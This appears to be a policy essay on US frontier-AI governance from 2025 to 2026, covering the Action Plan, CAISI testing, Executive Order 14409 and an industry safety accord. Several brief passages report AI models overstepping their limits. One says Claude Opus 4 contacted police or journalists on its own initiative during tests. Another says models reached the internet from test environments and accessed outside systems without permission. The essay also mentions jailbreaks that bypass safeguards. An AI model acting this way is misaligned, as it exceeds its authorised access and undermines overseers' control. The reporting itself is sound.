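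Biden had urged agencies to explain how existing laws applied to AI and to enforce them, but the 2025 plan described slow adoption as the main obstacle, blamed it partly on complex regulation, and called for a "try-first" culture across industry. It also directed a review of every Federal Trade Commission investigation begun under Biden, to ensure that none relied on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". Officials were also to review the commission's final orders and consent decrees and seek to modify or set aside any that imposed such a burden.

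If a government lifts duties from developers on the ground that the law already covers harmful uses, someone has to enforce that law. The FTC review pointed toward less enforcement. Aaron Klein and Jude Poirier, writing alongside Friedler, also complained that the administration had dismantled the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulated the dominant credit-scoring company. Ivan Lopez objected to the "try-first" approach in medicine, citing a review in which just 5% of studies of language models used real patient care data.

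### The government's own use of AI

The rules for federal agencies changed less. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 (*Memo 25-21*, 2025), which replaced M-24-10 on April 3, 2025, kept most of the old safeguards. But when the White House (2025) announced OMB's new memoranda, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow AI adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes."

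OMB merged the two earlier categories, AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety, into one called "high-impact AI". The criteria for inclusion are essentially unchanged. Before using such a system, an agency must still test it, complete an impact assessment and get an independent review. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and maintain suitable human oversight. When appropriate, the agency must give people harmed by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that cannot comply must still stop using the system.

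An agency's chief AI officer can still waive a practice on the same grounds, and the agency must now publish a summary of each waiver. Brookings found the continuity between the memoranda "more striking than the change".

M-25-21 dropped notice of an adverse decision and a general right to opt out from the minimum practices, so it does not guarantee the choice that the White House had promised air travelers who wanted to decline face recognition. It also removed election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent from the list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, although the deadline under M-24-10 had already passed in December 2024.

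### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The government's testing body continued to operate under Trump. The Commerce Department had founded the U.S. AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to let it test their models before public release. Both agreements were voluntary, so Trump's revocation did not end them. Elon Musk's xAI also signed an agreement during the Biden administration, though Egan and colleagues found it unclear how much information xAI or Google had shared.

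In June 2025 the department reorganized the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Dropping "safety" from the name fitted the administration's emphasis on innovation, but the new body continued much of the same work. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic both said that testing by CAISI and its British counterpart had helped them find vulnerabilities in their defenses against "jailbreaks", prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic also said that the two bodies had helped it improve its wider security and monitoring.

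The Action Plan also gave CAISI tasks that reflected the new administration's priorities: examining Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems, and helping write security standards for data centers that handle military and intelligence work. In late September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. CAISI found DeepSeek's models more expensive, susceptible to certain adversarial attacks and prone to advancing party narratives.

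CAISI had little money for this work. Egan and colleagues put its budget for fiscal year 2025 at between $10 million and $20 million, while Britain's institute was due to receive $88 million for 2026. They proposed giving CAISI $59.2 million a year. Hiring was a related problem, because people who can evaluate a frontier model can usually also help build one. The best-paid role in NIST's evaluation budget paid $164,000, while OpenAI was offering its own evaluators $200,000 to $370,000 plus equity.

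### The order on state laws

With no federal obligations on developers, states began to set their own. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers.

The Action Plan proposed withholding AI-related funds from states with "burdensome" rules but promised not to interfere with "prudent" ones. Bullock (2025) welcomed this approach in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* as a rejection of the broad moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate had removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Another attempt at a moratorium failed in Congress later that year (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*).

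On December 11, 2025, Trump took a harder line on state AI laws with Executive Order 14365. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge them in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" laws, and states on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money. Trump also asked for draft legislation to override conflicting state laws. It was to exempt child safety rules and states' own use of AI, among other subjects. His main example of a bad law was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which concerns decisions about people, so the order threatened state rules on the use of AI as well as those on developers.

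Section 6 might have restored a federal duty on developers. It directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on "whether to adopt a Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws, though the commission could decide against adopting one. The proceeding had to open within 90 days of Commerce publishing its list. If Commerce published on its deadline of March 11, 2026, the proceeding was due by June 9.

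The order did not override any state law by itself. Overriding one takes an act of Congress, a valid federal rule or a court decision, and the FCC's power to make such a rule is doubtful. In July, when the Action Plan raised a similar idea, Bullock thought it unlikely that authority over telecommunications services could support broad preemption of state AI laws.

In the order, Trump told Commerce to identify state laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, but two sections later he raised the possibility of a federal disclosure standard, which would also be subject to the First Amendment. A duty to report confidentially to an agency may be easier to defend than a duty to publish, but the order does not specify which kind the FCC should consider.

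### Whether voluntary sharing can last

The administration argued against mandatory duties mostly on grounds of speed and competition. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Rules that bind only American companies could help Chinese ones catch up. Early rules are also likely to rest on guesses. Egan and colleagues, who favored a stronger government role, accepted much of this. They argued that the pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, which more than 1,000 technology leaders and others called for in 2023, would have deprived the country of important breakthroughs.

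Supporters of revocation also cited Europe as a warning. European organizations contributed to just under a fifth of notable AI models in 2021 but only 5.2% in 2024. This is weak evidence against a reporting duty, because the European Union's AI Act imposed no obligations on developers until 2025 and so probably explains little of the fall, and Europe's technology rules are far broader than anything in Biden's order. The reports would have been a small burden for a large developer, so the better argument for revocation is that they might have led to heavier obligations.

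Some people who wanted stronger safety policy also liked parts of the plan. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, put the section on evaluating national security risks first in a list of ten highlights. He added that giving the government the staff, expertise and legal authority to guard against these risks should be a bipartisan priority. The plan did more to provide staff and expertise than legal authority. Stephanie Pell, another of the Brookings contributors, doubted that the government would have even the staff, given how many federal workers the administration had dismissed.

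Egan and colleagues thought voluntary sharing had worked so far but expected it to become harder to sustain. As models gain dangerous capabilities, honest testing is more likely to produce results that call for expensive safeguards or a delayed release. A company that reports such results can also look more dangerous than a competitor that doesn't. Anthropic, for example, drew criticism after it disclosed that Claude Opus 4, when prompted to take initiative in tests, often tried to report serious wrongdoing to the police or journalists. Later tests found that models from several other companies sometimes did the same.

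Their other evidence is mixed. Google had committed to report publicly on its models, but it published only a brief safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after release and a fuller one more than a month after release. This shows a company falling short of a public commitment under competitive pressure, but Google could still have shared information privately with the government. The more directly relevant evidence is a report that lawyers had advised one frontier developer against working with the government on weapons assessments because of the risk of liability and regulation. Mandatory reporting would help with the competitive pressure because it would apply to every large developer, but it would not remove the fear of liability unless the law also protected what companies disclosed.

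Egan and colleagues wanted the White House science office and CAISI to prepare a mandate in case voluntary sharing broke down, but did not ask for one immediately. They suggested that section 705 might be easier to justify once the dangers were better established. Preparation matters because an ordinary federal rule can take two or three years. A survey is much quicker. In 2024, BIS sent its questions to developers 88 days after Biden signed the order.

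## Voluntary review of frontier models in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic previewed a language model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model could find very complicated software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them, which greatly shortens the time a hacker needs to prepare an attack. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for public release. The Action Plan had predicted this kind of risk nine months earlier, but left testing to agreements between CAISI and willing companies.

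In May, several more companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The White House was also drafting an executive order inspired partly by Mythos, Scientific American reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Some officials publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. But Tech Policy Press found that the May draft was voluntary and explicitly ruled out licensing.

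Trump postponed the signing ceremony over his own concerns about the policy, according to O'Brien (2026), while Defense One (2026) attributed the delay to industry complaints of overregulation. Defense One also reported that an earlier outline of the order, seen by Nextgov/FCW, had asked developers for 90 days of access before public release. The order Trump signed on June 2 asks for up to 30 days.

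### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a review process. They had to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The order does not mention CAISI, and gives its parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role.

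A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The developer and the government choose the partners together.

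The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, though some accounts, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), count them back from public release. Under the order's text, a developer that plans to release a model to partners on September 1 and to the public on October 1 would give the government access on August 2 at the earliest. The 30 days are a maximum, so two days of access would fit the order's wording. The order does not require the developer to wait for the results or to fix what the testers find.

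Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause only prevents agencies from using section 3 as their authority for such a requirement, and section 5 leaves their existing legal powers intact. Defense One described the clause more broadly, as forbidding agencies to impose one.

The rest of the order mostly concerns people who use AI or need protection from it. Trump told CISA to help organizations such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. He also ordered the creation of a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, and told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Three days later, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, he directed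 national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to ensure the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable.

### The framework

The agencies' deadline was August 1. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would come to discuss it the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details of its contents. Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are reportedly taking part.

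The order also does not define its most important term, "covered frontier model", and the tests that determine the threshold are classified (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By contrast, the European Union's AI Act has public criteria for its risk tiers, as the law firm Cooley noted in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well or badly on the tests, and publishing them could show attackers which capabilities matter most. But outsiders cannot judge whether the NSA's threshold is sensible or whether it treats competing companies alike.

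### The suspension of two Anthropic models

Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic is complying with a government order* that on June 12 the government told the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic then took both models offline, according to Newsday's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The company probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

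The Commerce Department issued the instruction as an export control directive, though which legal provision it used is unclear. The directive's scope is unusual because, under Commerce's export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country.

Anthropic said the government had given no specific details of its security concern, according to *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) described reports that officials had found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic complied with the order but disputed its rationale. By July 1, the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported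 that the department had never explained the controls.

Biden's reporting duty could not have had this effect because it only let the government collect information. The suspension also happened before the June order's framework existed, so there was no agreed procedure for raising the concern before release. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the episode might affect companies' compliance. It could make developers more willing to accept an early review, to avoid a sudden suspension after release, or less willing, for fear that the review will give the government a reason for one.

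### Comparison with the 2023 duties

| | 2023 reporting duties | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute, under the interim thresholds | Measured cyber capability |
| Risks covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and influence on real or virtual events | Cyberattacks |
| Timing | From the planning of a training run onward | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
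| Legal force | Mandatory | Voluntary |

The new trigger avoids the main objection to the old one, because a model that can break into a bank's network qualifies even if its developer used little compute. But as with any performance threshold, the government can't apply it without a working model to test.

The June order covers a much narrower range of risks. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not become a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it, as the Action Plan recommended, but only if the developer consented to a separate agreement.

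The two policies compare more evenly on timing. The 2023 duties gave the government information earlier but did not tie it to a release date. The June order gives officials hands-on access shortly before outsiders get the model, when a warning can still help the organizations that would have to defend themselves.

Under Biden, the commitments companies made in July 2023 were voluntary but the reports were mandatory, although Scientific American described his approach as voluntary too. Neither the 2023 nor the 2026 order gave the government a new power to stop a model's release.

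### Arguments about a voluntary scheme

The Congressional Research Service noted that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to reveal the risks. The order also provides no new money, and Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Hackers could also target the sensitive details collected about models and vulnerabilities in federal systems.

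Nonparticipation is the hardest of these problems to fix within the order. Agencies can revise the threshold and Congress can provide money, but the order sets no penalty for developers that stay out. Companies that join may face more probing questions about their training data and red-team results, which gives them some reason not to. Representative Don Beyer, who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticized the order because companies could still release powerful models.

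Trump's stated reason for avoiding a mandate was economic. The order attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". According to JURIST, the White House also contrasted its work "hand-in-hand with American industry" with what it called Biden's top-down approach. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, since the 2023 reports would have cost a large developer little. A better argument for a voluntary process is that agencies could set it up in two months without new legislation or a lengthy rulemaking. Developers also have reasons to join, since they get expert testing and a say in choosing the trusted partners.

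The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considered the scheme voluntary in form but backed by substantial government machinery. The firm called the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. In doing so it overlooked CAISI's existing agreements, though the NSA's role and the classified threshold were new.

Some voluntary disclosure continued outside the framework. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had told the government first. This is good evidence that leading developers will sometimes share alarming findings early, but it is weak evidence of what a company would do if it expected its findings to delay a profitable release.

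### The September order and accord

A draft order to create an industry self-regulatory body had stalled by late August. On September 29, Trump signed a different order, and he and six technology executives signed an accord on safety. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President Vance used the occasion to promote working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

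The order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to webindia123's *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires nothing of developers and leaves existing regulations and contracts unchanged. For now, the new term has the same legal definition as the old one, but Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new statutory definition. That definition could affect developers if Congress adopted it in a law that regulates them.

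The accord asks for more. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". In the text quoted by webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company commits to four layers of control:

- monitoring its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensuring that they do not hack other systems;
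- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The monitoring covers more risks than the June order and begins much earlier. The earlier start matters because some recent failures occurred during testing, and a government review in the last month before release may come too late for such accidents. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed outside systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also reported incidents.

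None of this is binding law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Mascellino noted that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The audit reports go to a company's own board, and the four layers don't require the company to send them to the government. A company that falsely told customers it had done the audits might violate existing consumer protection law, but breaking the promise would not by itself bring a federal penalty.

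The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### Bills in Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, a kind of requirement that Trump's June order did not authorize. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER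 Act would not set binding federal safety standards for developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
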